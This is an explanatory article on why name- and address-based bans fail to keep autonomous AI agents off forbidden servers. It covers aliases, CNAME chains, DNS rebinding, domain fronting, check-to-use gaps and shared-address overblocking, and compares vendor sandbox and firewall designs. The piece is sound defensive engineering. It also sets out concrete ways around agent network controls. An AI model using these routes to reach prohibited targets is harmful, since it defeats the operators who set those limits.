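# Keeping autonomous agents off prohibited targets that have more than one name

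## Why banning a name can miss the target

An autonomous agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own steps. It can run commands, open web pages, edit files and send requests to other machines. Its operators, the people who deploy it, nearly always put something off limits. For example, they may let a maintenance agent restart web servers but forbid it to touch the payment system. To do this, they have to name the forbidden target, using a hostname such as billing.example.com, a numerical network address, a file path, an account number or a few words of ordinary English.

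Most things on a computer network have several names, and names get reassigned from one thing to another. An agent can therefore follow the wording of a ban and still act on what the operator wanted to protect, without trying to evade the ban. An agent that started ten minutes ago may have only the names to go on, so it may not know that "the invoice server" and the billing machine are the same computer, as someone who has worked in the office for a year would.

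### One server, five names

Suppose an operator tells a maintenance agent to stay away from billing.example.com, the server that runs the company's invoicing. That server also answers to pay.example.com, and both hostnames lead to the network address 203.0.113.10. An old link in the company wiki redirects to the server too, and staff call it "the invoice server" in the tickets the agent reads. The same address serves docs.example.com, which holds the company manuals that the agent needs and may use.

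The simplest ban compares the text of whatever name the agent uses with the string "billing.example.com". It gives these results:

| Name the agent uses | What the name reaches | Effect of the one-line ban |
|---|---|---|
| billing.example.com | invoicing | stops the agent, as intended |
| pay.example.com | invoicing | lets it through |
| 203.0.113.10 | invoicing or the manuals | lets it through |
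| the redirecting link | invoicing | lets it through, unless the check runs again after the redirect |
| "the invoice server" | invoicing | lets it through, unless the agent happens to turn the phrase into the banned hostname |
| docs.example.com | the manuals | lets it through, as intended |

Five names lead to invoicing, and the ban reliably catches only one. Banning the address as well, with a filter on every outgoing connection, catches all five because each ends in a connection to 203.0.113.10, but it also cuts the agent off from the manuals.

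### Leaks and overblocks

*On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations* (Saltzer, 1993; first appeared in 1982) offers a vocabulary for this problem. It treats file names, memory addresses and network addresses as examples of a single phenomenon. Each is linked to an object, and that link is found in a particular context. The link is called a binding, and resolution means following it from the name to the object, or target.

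Let N be the set of banned names, T the set of prohibited targets, and d(n,t) the target that name n reaches at time t. The two possible errors are then:

- a **leak**: n is outside N, but d(n,t) is in T;
- an **overblock**: n is in N, but d(n,t) is outside T.

In the running example, the set of prohibited targets, T, contains only the invoicing service, and the set of banned names, N, contains only billing.example.com. The service's other four names are leaks, because an agent can still use them to reach it. There are no overblocks, because the ban doesn't block any permitted target.

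P(t) is the set of all names that reach a prohibited target at time t. Leaks are names in P(t) but not in N, overblocks are names in N but not in P(t), and the ban is exact only when the two sets are equal. The operator controls N, but network administrators, wiki editors and the speaking habits of colleagues determine P(t), and probably no one has a complete list of it.

When would the two sets be equal? Suppose the operator writes down one correct name for each prohibited target. The list is exact if four conditions hold:

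1. No target has more than one name.
2. No name ever changes its target.
3. Each name reaches only one target.
4. A name reaches the same target from everywhere.

Under these conditions, the only name that reaches a prohibited target is the one on the list, because the target has no other. Every name on the list also still reaches a prohibited target, as it did when the operator wrote it down. So unless the operator made a mistake in writing the list, any mismatch between the list and the prohibited targets means that at least one condition has failed.

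**Aliases** break the first condition. An alias is a second name for the same target, as pay.example.com is for the invoicing service. It enlarges P(t) but doesn't change N, so under a list of banned names it produces only leaks. Saltzer describes an early case on Ethernet, the standard for local networks, where each interface has a 48-bit identifier. If a machine connects to one Ethernet at two points, and others need to address each point separately, it must use two identifiers. Network records that treat the identifier as the machine's name then list one machine as two, and a ban on one identifier would leave the machine reachable through the other.

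**Rebinding over time** can produce both errors at once. In another of Saltzer's examples, a network table records that an information service called DIALOG runs on node 5. Later, DIALOG moves to node 6 and a "Pipe-fitting Service" starts up on node 5. An operator who had banned node 5 to protect DIALOG would now block the Pipe-fitting Service and let the agent reach DIALOG, even though the list had not changed. The same thing happens in the running example if the company moves invoicing to a new address and leaves the manuals where they are.

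Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, a document of the Internet Architecture Board, point out that a site can easily escape an address block by changing one record in the DNS, the directory that turns hostnames into addresses, and setting up the new address on its server. They conclude that a block set up once is unlikely to last. Someone has to keep adding entries to the blocklist and removing old ones, and it can be hard to tell when an entry is obsolete.

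**Shared addresses** are harder to fix than an outdated list. The address 203.0.113.10 reaches both invoicing and the manuals, and the server chooses between them by the hostname in the request. Strictly, d(n,t) is then a set of targets, some inside T and some outside. If the operator bans the address, the manuals become an overblock; otherwise, invoicing remains a leak. No edit to a list of addresses avoids both, because the address doesn't distinguish the two services. Barnes and colleagues note that filters that inspect traffic are less likely to affect unrelated services at the same address, but may be more complex, less efficient or easier to get around.

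**Name collisions** occur when one name refers to two different targets, depending on where or when the agent resolves it. Inside a test network, billing.example.com might lead to a harmless copy of the invoicing system, while on the open internet it leads to the real one. A ban meant for the real system would also block the copy, and a permission meant for the copy would also allow access to the real system. To cover such cases, t has to represent where the agent resolves the name as well as when. Collisions are a practical danger. In a 2026 security test, for example, the made-up name of a target company matched a real domain, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

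### Default, place and timing of the check

So far the operator has used a denylist, which lists what is forbidden and leaves everything else open. An allowlist permits only what it lists. If it contained only docs.example.com, all five names for the invoicing service would fail the check, including any that the operator had never heard of.

Leak and overblock are defined as before, except that N is now every name not on the allowlist. An unlisted alias of a forbidden target no longer matters, but an unlisted alias of a permitted target is now an overblock. Rebinding can still cause leaks, because an administrator could point docs.example.com at the invoicing service. Barnes and colleagues, who use the older terms "blacklist" and "whitelist", observe that sandboxes and similar closed environments usually need an allowlist, since the range of permitted communication is narrow. Omissions from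 an allowlist are also easier to notice, because the agent fails at its task and somebody complains. An omission from a denylist can go unnoticed for a long time because it doesn't interrupt the work.

A rule also needs an enforcement point, the place where something checks it. For an agent this may be the prompt, the tool the agent calls, a proxy on the network or the target itself. Barnes and colleagues list eight ways to prevent a single web request from succeeding, spread over the two endpoints, the network between them and the name directory. The choice of enforcement point matters because different names are available at different points. In the running example, an instruction in the prompt has to cover "the invoice server", a check in the browsing tool has to cover the wiki link, and a network filter has to cover 203.0.113.10. The invoicing service receives the request whatever name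 led to it, so a check at the target needs no list of the target's names. But such a check requires the cooperation of whoever runs the target, which an operator who wants to keep an agent off other people's machines often lacks.

A correct check can go out of date before the agent acts on it. The interval between the two is the check-use gap, which security engineers call "time of check to time of use". In the running example, a tool might look up docs.example.com, find a harmless address and approve the request. An administrator might then point the hostname at the invoicing service before the tool looks it up again to connect.

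Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, find this interval between an agent's successive tool calls. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. They excluded tasks that contain planted malicious instructions or need fewer than two tool calls, then reviewed the remaining 66 by hand. In 56 of these, an earlier call reads something and a later call relies on it being unchanged. The study counted tasks where this could cause a failure, not actual failures, and the tasks involve things like inboxes and calendars rather than prohibited machines. Still, the result suggests that the pattern is common in agent work.

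The gap is also long for a computer, averaging 1.70 seconds in the messaging environment. When Lilienthal and Hong fused the two calls into a single tool, so that the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call, the average fell to 0.07 seconds. This leaves much less time for a binding to change, though still some. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on the subject: *Mind the Gap* and one that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents.

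### Two readings of "do not touch X"

Whether an action breaks a ban depends partly on what the operator meant by the ban. Philosophers of language have studied a closely related ambiguity since Gottlob Frege's 1892 essay on sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus, but a person who does not know this can believe something about the morning star and deny it about the evening star.

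Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) distinguishes attitudes about a thing from attitudes about a description. In its best-known example, a man named Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and thinks he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen, at the beach, a man he knows vaguely as a pillar of the community, and does not suspect him at all. He doesn't realize that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. An agent can make the same mistake when billing.example.com and pay.example.com are names for one server. If it is banned from billing.example.com, it may avoid the server under that name but log in to it as pay.example.com.

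Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* gives a test for telling the readings apart. A sentence is about the thing (*de re*) if replacing a name in it with another name for the same thing never makes a true sentence false. Otherwise it is about the description (*de dicto*). An order is neither true nor false, but one can ask the operator whether it still applies after the swap. If "do not touch billing.example.com" also forbids touching pay.example.com, another name for the same server, the operator meant the server. Philosophers still disagree about how to analyse such sentences, and some criticise Quine's own solution, but an operator can use the test without settling that dispute.

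The operator usually means to ban the thing itself rather than a particular name for it, because restarting a server or altering an invoice does the same harm whichever name the agent typed. But some bans apply to a role. "Do not touch the production database" probably means whichever database is in production, so if the company promotes the standby copy overnight, the ban should move to the new machine and stop covering the old one. T usually stays fixed even when its names change, but when the ban applies to a role, T changes whenever something else comes to fit the description.

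Even when an operator means to ban what a name refers to, it can also be unclear which thing that is. Saltzer distinguishes the service, the computer it runs on and the point where that computer joins the network, each of which can change while the others stay the same. An operator who bans billing.example.com might want to protect the invoicing service wherever it runs, or one fragile machine and everything on it. In the second case, the manuals at docs.example.com would also be off limits if they were on that machine.

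Comparing strings cannot settle any of this, and the problem is not limited to names. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the same command can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. A filter that blocks the pattern "delete file" stops routine cleanup as well as sabotage.

Operators can choose from three kinds of rule. A name-based rule, such as the one-line ban, compares the name the agent uses with a list of names or patterns. A semantic rule describes the target in words, such as "any system that issues invoices", and a model or a person judges whether an action fits the description. An ownership-based rule depends on who owns or controls the target, so an operator could put all the finance department's systems off limits without listing their hostnames.

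## Banning hostnames

A request for a web page uses the site's name several times, in different forms. Suppose the maintenance agent finds a link to pay.example.com/invoices in a ticket and opens it. The program that fetches the page extracts the hostname from the link, converts it to a standard spelling, looks up its address and connects. It then sends the hostname while setting up encryption, and again inside the encrypted request. The server may redirect the program to another link, which restarts the process. An operator can put a filter at any of these steps, and each placement misses different aliases.

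### Reading the link

The fetching program first parses the link, splitting it into parts such as the host and the path. A filter that searches the unparsed text for "billing.example.com" wrongly blocks a page of the manuals if that string appears in the page's path. It also lets through any spelling of the hostname that the operator did not expect.

Checking only the start of the text is no better. According to *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass*, an entry in the Vulners vulnerability database, Anthropic's coding agent once checked for trusted domains such as docs.python.org by comparing only the beginnings of strings. The owner of a domain can put any words in front of it, so a longer hostname that begins with "docs.python.org" may belong to a stranger. A sound comparison starts at the right-hand end and matches whole dot-separated parts, since otherwise notgithub.com would pass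 as github.com.

Two programs can also extract different hosts from the same link. The syntax allows a username before an "@" sign, and parsers differ in how they treat stray backslashes and unusual characters. If the filter uses one parser and the fetching tool another, the filter may approve docs.example.com while the tool connects to billing.example.com. To prevent this, the software should parse the link once and pass the resulting hostname, rather than the original text, to whatever makes the connection.

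The next step is to reduce the hostname to a canonical form, a single spelling that stands for all the others. Hostnames ignore the difference between capital and small letters, and they may end in a dot, so "BILLING.example.com." is another spelling of the banned name. Numerical addresses also have variants, some of them ambiguous. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox, which restricts the shell commands that the agent runs, gives the example of `::1:443`. This could be a single IPv6 address, or the address `::1` followed by port 443. Claude Code blocks every possible reading of an ambiguous denylist entry, and it never lets an allowlist entry permit more than the operator wrote. Both rules accept some unnecessary blocking to avoid letting a prohibited connection through. However, a denylist entry with no valid reading blocks nothing, so a typing mistake can still cancel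 a ban.

Unicode, the standard that covers the world's alphabets, includes characters that look alike. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation from the period of its Claude 4.6 models, warns that "amazon.com" written with a Cyrillic "а" looks the same but is a different domain. Such a name is not an alias, because it leads to a different target, and it mostly endangers people who approve a link by eye or copy it into a list. Other Unicode characters do produce aliases, because some parsers convert them to ordinary letters, and a filter that compares names before the conversion misses the match. Anthropic advises operators to use plain ASCII names where possible and to test their filters with look-alikes. Comparing names in the ASCII encoding that the DNS uses also helps, because a Cyrillic letter no longer looks like a Latin one in that encoding.

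### Looking up the address

The program then looks up the hostname's address in the DNS. The lookup may instead return a CNAME record, which marks the hostname as an alias for another name, and the lookup continues with that name. Suppose pay.example.com has a CNAME record pointing to billing.example.com, while billing.example.com and docs.example.com each have an address record for 203.0.113.10.

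A filter that checks only the requested name lets pay.example.com through, but one that checks the whole chain of DNS answers finds the banned name billing.example.com and can block the request. If the administrator had instead given pay.example.com its own address record, the chain would contain no banned name. The filter could then check only the address, which the manuals share.

An operator can also have the DNS server refuse to resolve banned names. This doesn't stop the agent from connecting to an IP address it already has, such as one copied from a ticket, because that requires no lookup. Blocking those addresses requires a filter on the connection itself.

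### The name in the encrypted connection

Web traffic normally uses the encryption protocol TLS. One server may host many sites, so the client specifies the hostname it wants in its first message, in a field called Server Name Indication. This field is usually unencrypted, so a filter on the network can read it without decrypting any traffic.

AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* shows how AWS customers can filter an agent's browser in this way. The browser runs in a private part of the network, and all its traffic passes through a firewall that compares the TLS name with an allowlist. The firewall has to let each connection open before deciding, because the name arrives only afterward. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a similar firewall for agents that run in automated software builds. It reads the TLS name for encrypted requests, checks a blocklist and then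 an allowlist, and refuses anything on neither list.

Neither filter can read the path in this mode, so a rule cannot permit docs.example.com/manuals and forbid docs.example.com/invoices. They also cannot read the Host header, the line in the encrypted request that specifies which site the server should return. A client can therefore put a permitted name in the TLS field and a forbidden one in the Host header, a technique called domain fronting. It works only if the server accepts the mismatch, which is most likely when both sites are on one server, as invoicing and the manuals are. Anthropic acknowledges that code in its sandbox could reach hosts outside the allowlist this way, and AWS warns similarly about manipulated headers.

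Domain fronting is usually deliberate, so it matters most when an agent runs hostile code or follows planted instructions. But something similar can happen by accident, because an HTTP/2 client may reuse an open connection for a second hostname if that hostname has the same address and the server's certificate covers both. An agent that had just read the manuals could then request an invoice over the same connection, and the only hostname visible to the filter would be docs.example.com.

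The TLS name may also be missing. AWS notes that browsers increasingly use Encrypted Client Hello, which hides it. The operator must then block these connections or decrypt them.

To decrypt traffic, a proxy accepts the agent's encrypted connection in the destination's place, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. It can then check the path and compare the Host header with the approved name. GitHub offers this as an option and lists its drawbacks. The agent's container has to trust a certificate authority that the firewall creates, the proxy can read everything the agent sends and receives, and programs that accept only a particular certificate stop working. GitHub limits the risk by creating a new authority for each session, valid for at most a day, and deleting its key afterwards.

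### Redirects

A filter that checks only the first hostname approves an old wiki link that redirects to billing.example.com, even if that hostname is banned. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one reason a list of trusted sites is not enough, since many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere.

When a redirect leads to another host, a fetch tool can let the model decide whether to follow it. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an outside analysis, reports that Claude Code's fetch tool automatically follows redirects only within the same host. If a redirect leads elsewhere, the tool returns the new address to the model, which has to make a second call to go there, so the new hostname gets its own check. The fetch tool from Docker, a maker of container software, drops any headers the operator supplied, including login credentials,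 when a redirect leads to another host. This protects the credentials but does not keep the agent away from the second host.

### An answer that changes after the check

Even a correct list can fail if DNS returns one address to the filter and another to the fetching tool. This attack, called DNS rebinding, exploits the gap between checking a hostname and connecting to it.

Suppose the operator lets the agent visit a supplier's website, supplier.example. The operator's company also has an administration page for invoicing at 10.0.0.25, which is reachable only from inside its network. An attacker has taken control of the supplier's DNS records. When the filter looks up supplier.example, the attacker's DNS server returns the supplier's usual public address, and the filter approves the request. The fetching tool then looks up the name again, but this time the server returns 10.0.0.25, so the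 agent's request goes to the administration page.

Internal addresses are attractive targets because services there often give access to anyone who can connect. On many cloud machines, for example, a request to 169.254.169.254 can return login credentials for the cloud account.

The repair is to give the lookup and the connection to a single proxy:

1. The proxy runs outside the agent's reach, and the agent has no other route to the network.
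2. The proxy checks the hostname and looks it up itself, checking any aliases on the way.
3. It refuses internal addresses unless the operator has listed them as exceptions.
4. It connects to the address it has just checked, without a second lookup. Engineers call this pinning.
5. It treats every redirect as a new request.

Pinning closes the gap between lookup and connection because there is no longer a second answer to exploit. The proxy also settles disagreements between parsers, since it connects to the same hostname that it checked. In the running example, a proxy that bans billing.example.com and also refuses requests for bare addresses would give these results:

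| Name the agent uses | Result at the proxy |
|---|---|
| billing.example.com | refuses the name |
| pay.example.com | follows the CNAME record to billing.example.com and refuses |
| 203.0.113.10 | refuses, because the request has no hostname |
| the redirecting link | allows the first request and refuses the second |
| "the invoice server" | depends on which name the agent turns the phrase into, and refuses all four above |
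| docs.example.com | allows the request |

This is much better than the one-line ban, but it still depends on how the company set up its names. If pay.example.com had its own address record, the proxy would let it through unless the operator listed it separately. Domain fronting would also get past the proxy unless the proxy decrypted the traffic. And if the manuals server could fetch and return invoices on request, the agent could reach invoicing through docs.example.com without any forbidden name appearing in its own traffic.

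Agent makers have built parts of this design into their products. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the proxy for its coding agent, Codex, blocks a hostname if the lookup fails or leads to a non-public address, even if the hostname is on the allowlist. OpenAI calls the check "best-effort" and says that it reduces the risk of rebinding, but that eliminating the risk would require pinning. It advises operators who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower layer of the network.

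Anthropic's proxy also runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, sandboxed commands can reach the network only through the proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy settings cannot connect. Since version 2.1.284 of Claude Code, the proxy has looked up each approved hostname and refused it if it resolves only to local addresses, which include the cloud credentials address and the user's own machine. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. The check permits private company addresses such as 10.0.0.25 so that agents can use intranet sites, and it would not stop the rebinding attack on the administration page. Codex's default would block 10.0.0.25 whenever its check found it, but it would also block every legitimate intranet site. Docker's sandbox permits all traffic by default except to a list of blocked address ranges. It checks the resolved address of any name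 that the operator has not explicitly allowed, which catches other names for the local machine, such as "ip6-localhost".

Testing has lagged behind these designs in at least one case. *Domain & Network Integration Test Analysis* (2026), a February review of GitHub's agent firewall, examines 56 tests. These cover capital letters, trailing dots, bare addresses and a look-alike ending, but not DNS rebinding, redirects to internal addresses, domain fronting or chains of CNAME records. None of the tests used the firewall's option for blocking a domain, although one was titled "should block specific domain even when parent is allowed". The firewall may have handled these untested cases correctly.

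### CNAME cloaking as a natural experiment

Ad blockers and privacy tools have tested hostname bans on a very large scale. They use denylists of hostnames and link patterns to stop browsers from contacting companies that track users across websites. These companies have a financial reason to get around the lists, and the websites that use their services are often willing to help.

CNAME cloaking is one way to get around a hostname ban. In an example from *A machine learning approach for detecting CNAME cloaking-based tracking on the Web* (2020), the site example.com creates the subdomain a.example.com and uses a CNAME record to point it to metric.tracker.com. The browser requests a.example.com, which looks like part of the site the user is visiting, so a list that bans tracker.com doesn't match the request.

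*SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, dates the first description of the practice to 2014. Trackers adopted it widely later in the decade in response to browsers' tracking protections, so the bans themselves encouraged trackers to take new names.

Dimova, Acar and colleagues studied CNAME tracking over time in *The CNAME of the Game* (2021). They used public website crawls from the HTTP Archive and added their own crawl with a modified version of Tracker Radar Collector (van de Noort, *A Study of CNAME Cloaking based Tracking on Dutch Websites*). They found CNAME tracking on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular websites (PortSwigger, *Whack-a-mole game in play between trackers and ad blockers*).

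Aliases under a site's own domain got trackers past the lists, and they can also give those trackers the site's cookies, including ones that keep a user logged in, because browsers decide which cookies to send partly by hostname. AdGuard, which makes blocking software, reports in *Gotta catch 'em all* that the same study found cookie leaks on 95% of the sites that used such trackers. An agent's tool could leak a company password in the same way if it attached the password to every request under example.com, including requests to aliases that lead to outside servers.

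Blockers responded by looking up the aliases and checking the results against their lists. When and where they do the lookup matters. *Towards Understanding First-Party Cookie Tracking in the Field* (2022) criticises earlier measurements for looking up names on different machines and at different times from the web crawl, a method that assumes DNS answers do not vary. Its own crawl recorded the actual DNS lookup made for each request.

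Looking up aliases works less well against newer methods such as server-side tracking, in which the browser sends data to a server the website controls and that server forwards it to the tracking company. The browser may never contact the tracker, just as the agent in the running example might get invoices through the manuals server. *SST-Guard* (2026) examined websites that run Google Analytics, Google's visitor-measurement service, in this way. About 21% of the domains involved used CNAME records, but these led to general-purpose cloud servers rather than to a known tracker, so a blocker that followed the alias could still find no match on its list.

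*From Third-Party to First-Party* (Böttger, Khouja and colleagues, 2026) reports a crawl of about 25,000 sites through connections in Germany and the United States. It found techniques related to first-party or server-side tracking on more than 54% of the sites analysed. The study drew on a wider range of sites than the 2021 one and counted several techniques besides CNAME cloaking, so its figure does not represent a fivefold rise. The researchers inferred tracking from long-lived identifying cookies and could not observe what servers did with the data. They set their browser to reject third-party cookies, which may have led some sites to use first-party ones instead.

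The same study found existing blocklists largely ineffective against first-party tracking. Böttger and colleagues then wrote 181 rules based on the parameters in tracking requests, regardless of hostname. The rules blocked 63% more first-party tracking requests than the existing lists, with little damage to the pages. When a target can use any hostname, a filter may work better if it looks for something in the requests that stays the same.

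These percentages don't estimate how often an agent would reach a forbidden server by accident. Tracking companies deliberately set up aliases to get around the lists, whereas a company protecting its own invoicing system can read its own DNS records, and its administrators aren't trying to evade the ban. Tracking is a closer comparison when the forbidden target belongs to an outsider who wants the agent to visit.

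### Hostname rules in current agents

Agent makers mostly recommend allowlists, with a denylist for exceptions. In Codex's proxy, for example, a denial always overrides a permission, and in GitHub's firewall an operator can permit a whole domain but block one internal subdomain. Developers who use web search and fetching through Anthropic's API can list either allowed domains or blocked ones, but not both in the same request (*Server tools*).

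The same entry can cover different hostnames in different products. According to the companies' documentation, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains in the firewall for GitHub's Copilot coding agent, but not in OpenAI's Codex.

| Filter | What example.com covers | How to include subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex proxy | only that exact host | `**.example.com` covers the domain and its subdomains |
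| Anthropic's web search and fetch | the domain and its subdomains | automatic; `*.example.com` causes an error |
| GitHub's Copilot firewall | the domain and its subdomains | automatic |
| AWS Network Firewall | no subdomains | put a dot first: `.example.com` |

An operator who copies a denylist unchanged from one product to another may therefore leave some targets unblocked. A ban on billing.example.com in Anthropic's web tools also covers eu.billing.example.com, but the same entry in Codex does not. Paths cause a similar problem. Anthropic's search tool accepts entries such as example.com/blog, but its fetch tool matches only domains, so an entry with a path in its list of blocked domains blocks nothing.

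Allowlist entries can also cover far more than the operator intends. AWS warns that permitting `.amazonaws.com` also allows access to public storage and other services that its customers run under that domain. But a list that is too narrow breaks pages, because a permitted site may load images and scripts from other domains, which operators then have to add.

A hostname filter also covers only the tools whose traffic passes through it. Anthropic's sandbox is off by default and applies to shell commands, so its list of allowed domains does not limit Claude Code's separate fetch tool, which has its own permission rules. GitHub's Copilot firewall covers processes that the agent starts from its command line, but not Model Context Protocol servers, which connect the agent to outside tools. With either product, an agent could reach billing.example.com under its banned name by using a tool that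 the filter does not cover, unless the name is also banned for that tool. Codex has network access off by default, but if an operator turns it on without also enabling the proxy, the agent's ordinary commands can connect anywhere.

OpenAI's January 2026 post on links describes a check on the exact URL instead of its domain. An independent crawler builds an index of public web pages without access to any user's conversations. Before an agent automatically opens a URL, the system checks whether it is in the index. If it is, the agent can open it. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning and asks for approval. OpenAI uses the same check for browsing in Atlas, its web browser, and for its Deep Research tool.

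The check is meant to stop an agent from leaking private data inside a URL. An attacker might trick the agent into opening a link that ends with the user's email address, then read the address in the server's logs. A URL that was already public is much less likely to contain such a secret. But the check does not enforce a ban on a particular target, so the agent could still open a forbidden page that was public. In the running example, the check would probably stop a link to a private invoice, but it would probably also stop a link to a private page of the manuals. OpenAI accepts a similar drawback for websites that ask it not to catalogue them, since users have to confirm every link to those sites.

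## Banning address ranges

An operator can catch most aliases that get around a hostname ban by banning addresses instead, because every connection goes to an address. Listing addresses one at a time is tedious, so operators often ban a range of consecutive addresses.

Engineers write ranges in CIDR notation, as an address, a slash and a number. Addresses in IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, are 32 bits long, and the number after the slash is how many starting bits all addresses in the range share. In 203.0.113.0/24, the first 24 bits stay the same and the other 32 − 24 = 8 can vary, so the range contains 2^8 = 256 addresses, from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. A range ending in /n contains 2^(32−n) addresses, so a /32 is a single address and a /16 contains 65,536. To apply a ban, a filter checks whether the first n bits of the destination match those of the range.

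An address seems closer to the target than a hostname does. Encryption doesn't hide it, as Barnes and colleagues note, because the network needs it to deliver the data. A range also covers machines the operator doesn't know about, such as a second invoicing server the company sets up at 203.0.113.11. Address bans are also easy to apply. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, criticizes them in *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) but concedes that they take the least effort and that most network equipment supports them.

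An address is only a location. Cloudflare quotes the 1981 specification of the Internet Protocol: "A name indicates what we seek. An address indicates where it is." Banning an address blocks the target and nothing else only if nothing else uses that address, the target has no other address, and its address doesn't change.

### Many owners at one address

On the early web, a browser sent the server only the name of the file it wanted, so two websites on one server needed separate addresses. Version 1.1 of HTTP, the web's protocol, added the hostname to the request, which let one address serve any number of sites.

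Edelman (2003), in *Web Sites Sharing IP Addresses*, examined 20.1 million sites under .com, .net and .org in December 2002. Of these, 87.3% shared an address with at least one other site, and 69.8% were on a server with at least 50. Sites sharing an address often had nothing in common. CDT, a US digital-rights group, used Edelman's data to show that the website of an alderman in Annapolis, Maryland, shared its address with a site for dirty jokes and at least 344 other domains. Someone writing a ban can't easily check which other sites use an address, because the DNS maps names to addresses and has no complete index in the other direction.

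Sharing has grown since then. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that only 0.2% of domains under the same three endings had an address to themselves in February 2025, compared with 12.7% of the sites in Edelman's survey. The two studies used somewhat different methods, but that can't explain such a large gap. Popular sites share addresses too. Only 9% of the top million domains, and 19% of the top hundred, had an address that no other domain in the same group used. One of the four researchers works for Cloudflare, whose business depends on shared addresses, though the figures for the three endings come from a public archive of DNS records.

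Much of this sharing comes from shared hosting, in which one company runs many customers' sites on the same servers, and from content delivery networks (CDNs) such as Cloudflare's. A CDN answers visitors' requests for its customers from servers in many cities. The customers point their DNS records at the CDN's addresses, which many of them share.

In August 2022, an Austrian court ordered internet providers to block 11 Cloudflare addresses to stop 14 websites that copyright holders had complained about. By Cloudflare's count, thousands of other sites became unreachable in Austria over two days. Providers had previously carried out such orders by blocking names in the DNS. According to TorrentFreak (2023), the country's telecoms regulator later found that the address blocks violated net neutrality rules, which limit providers' freedom to interfere with traffic.

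Cloudflare also cites a much larger count from Russia. The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak nonprofit, found that Russia was blocking 6.52 million internet resources in June 2017, 97% of which were not the intended targets.

### The Spanish football blocks

In December 2024, a court in Barcelona instructed Spanish internet providers to block addresses linked to pirated broadcasts of LaLiga, the country's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025 and normally last only as long as the matches. In March 2025, LaLiga's president said they covered about 3,000 addresses every weekend.

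The most detailed count of the side effects is OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, used connection tests that volunteers ran in Spain between January and June 2026. It generally counted an address as blocked if more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed within an hour and fewer than 1% failed from a control machine in Frankfurt. It then looked up 9.2 million domains to see which used the blocked addresses.

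About 554,500 of them, or 6%, did so at some point. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains on several Spanish networks. These included the websites of the Australian Senate and several branches of Amnesty International, Amazon storage addresses, and the registry for Terraform, a tool that developers use to set up servers. A coding agent in Spain that needed Amazon storage or the Terraform registry might have failed during a match without its operator knowing why.

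Of the 7,441 affected addresses OONI found, it identified 7,334 on one provider, Digi Mobil, which intercepted connections with a false certificate. Those addresses hosted only 10,759 domains, so about 107 addresses accounted for nearly all the others. Cloudflare's main network had 90% of the affected domains, and a single address at Squarespace, a website-building company, had 18,592. Amazon, which often gives customers addresses of their own, had more than half of the affected addresses but only about 2% of the domains. How much an address ban overblocks therefore depends heavily on how the hosting company divides its addresses among customers.

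OONI inferred the effect on the 554,500 sites from their addresses, without trying to open each one. For the months before May, it had to rely on later DNS data. The total also includes the pirate sites. But the volunteers' tests covered only some addresses, so OONI considers its count a lower bound. Cloudflare paid for part of the work, but OONI says it worked independently.

LaLiga estimates that illegal broadcasts cost Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year. A match lasts about two hours, so removing a stream the next day does little good. OONI summarises the technical case for blocking addresses, drawing on a 2023 paper by the EU's Intellectual Property Office. Some hosting companies refuse to cooperate, and some streaming servers feed piracy apps directly without a domain name, which leaves only the address to block. Since a few servers may supply many piracy services, blocking a small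 number of addresses can be effective.

LaLiga also holds Cloudflare responsible for the harm to other customers. In a statement quoted by Xataka On, it accuses Cloudflare of "knowingly protecting criminal organisations for profit". Bloomberg (2026) reports that about 38% of the infringing addresses were linked to Cloudflare. Cloudflare and a Spanish security group asked the court to overturn the blocks. In a ruling that predates OONI's measurements, a judge refused, saying they had presented no evidence of damage, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*.

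Cloudflare replies that it cannot remove material it doesn't host from the internet, and that LaLiga went ahead despite the effect on other sites. It argues that authorities should have illegal content removed at its source. It also objects that visitors to a blocked address see only a failed connection, and that a site's owner may learn of the block only from complaints. TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain’s blocking of illegal football streams* reports that Cloudflare has since appealed to Spain's Constitutional Court.

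The main disagreement is over who should bear the consequences of blocking shared addresses, and both companies have money at stake. As a compromise, the EU paper recommends blocking only during the live event and leaving out ranges known to contain shared hosting. Most Spanish providers blocked only during matches, but the blocks clearly included shared addresses. Camiña (2026) reported in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* that the blocks resumed with the new season.

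An agent's operator rarely faces LaLiga's problem, because the operator's own proxy can usually read the hostname as well as the address. The operator then has little reason to ban a shared address outright, unless the agent could connect without giving a hostname.

### One owner at many addresses

A range ban doesn't fully block a target that also has an address outside the range. Many servers have a second address in IPv6, the newer system with 128-bit addresses. If the invoicing server also answers at 2001:db8::10, a ban on 203.0.113.0/24 won't cover that address. Barnes and colleagues warn that some filters recognise only IPv4 traffic.

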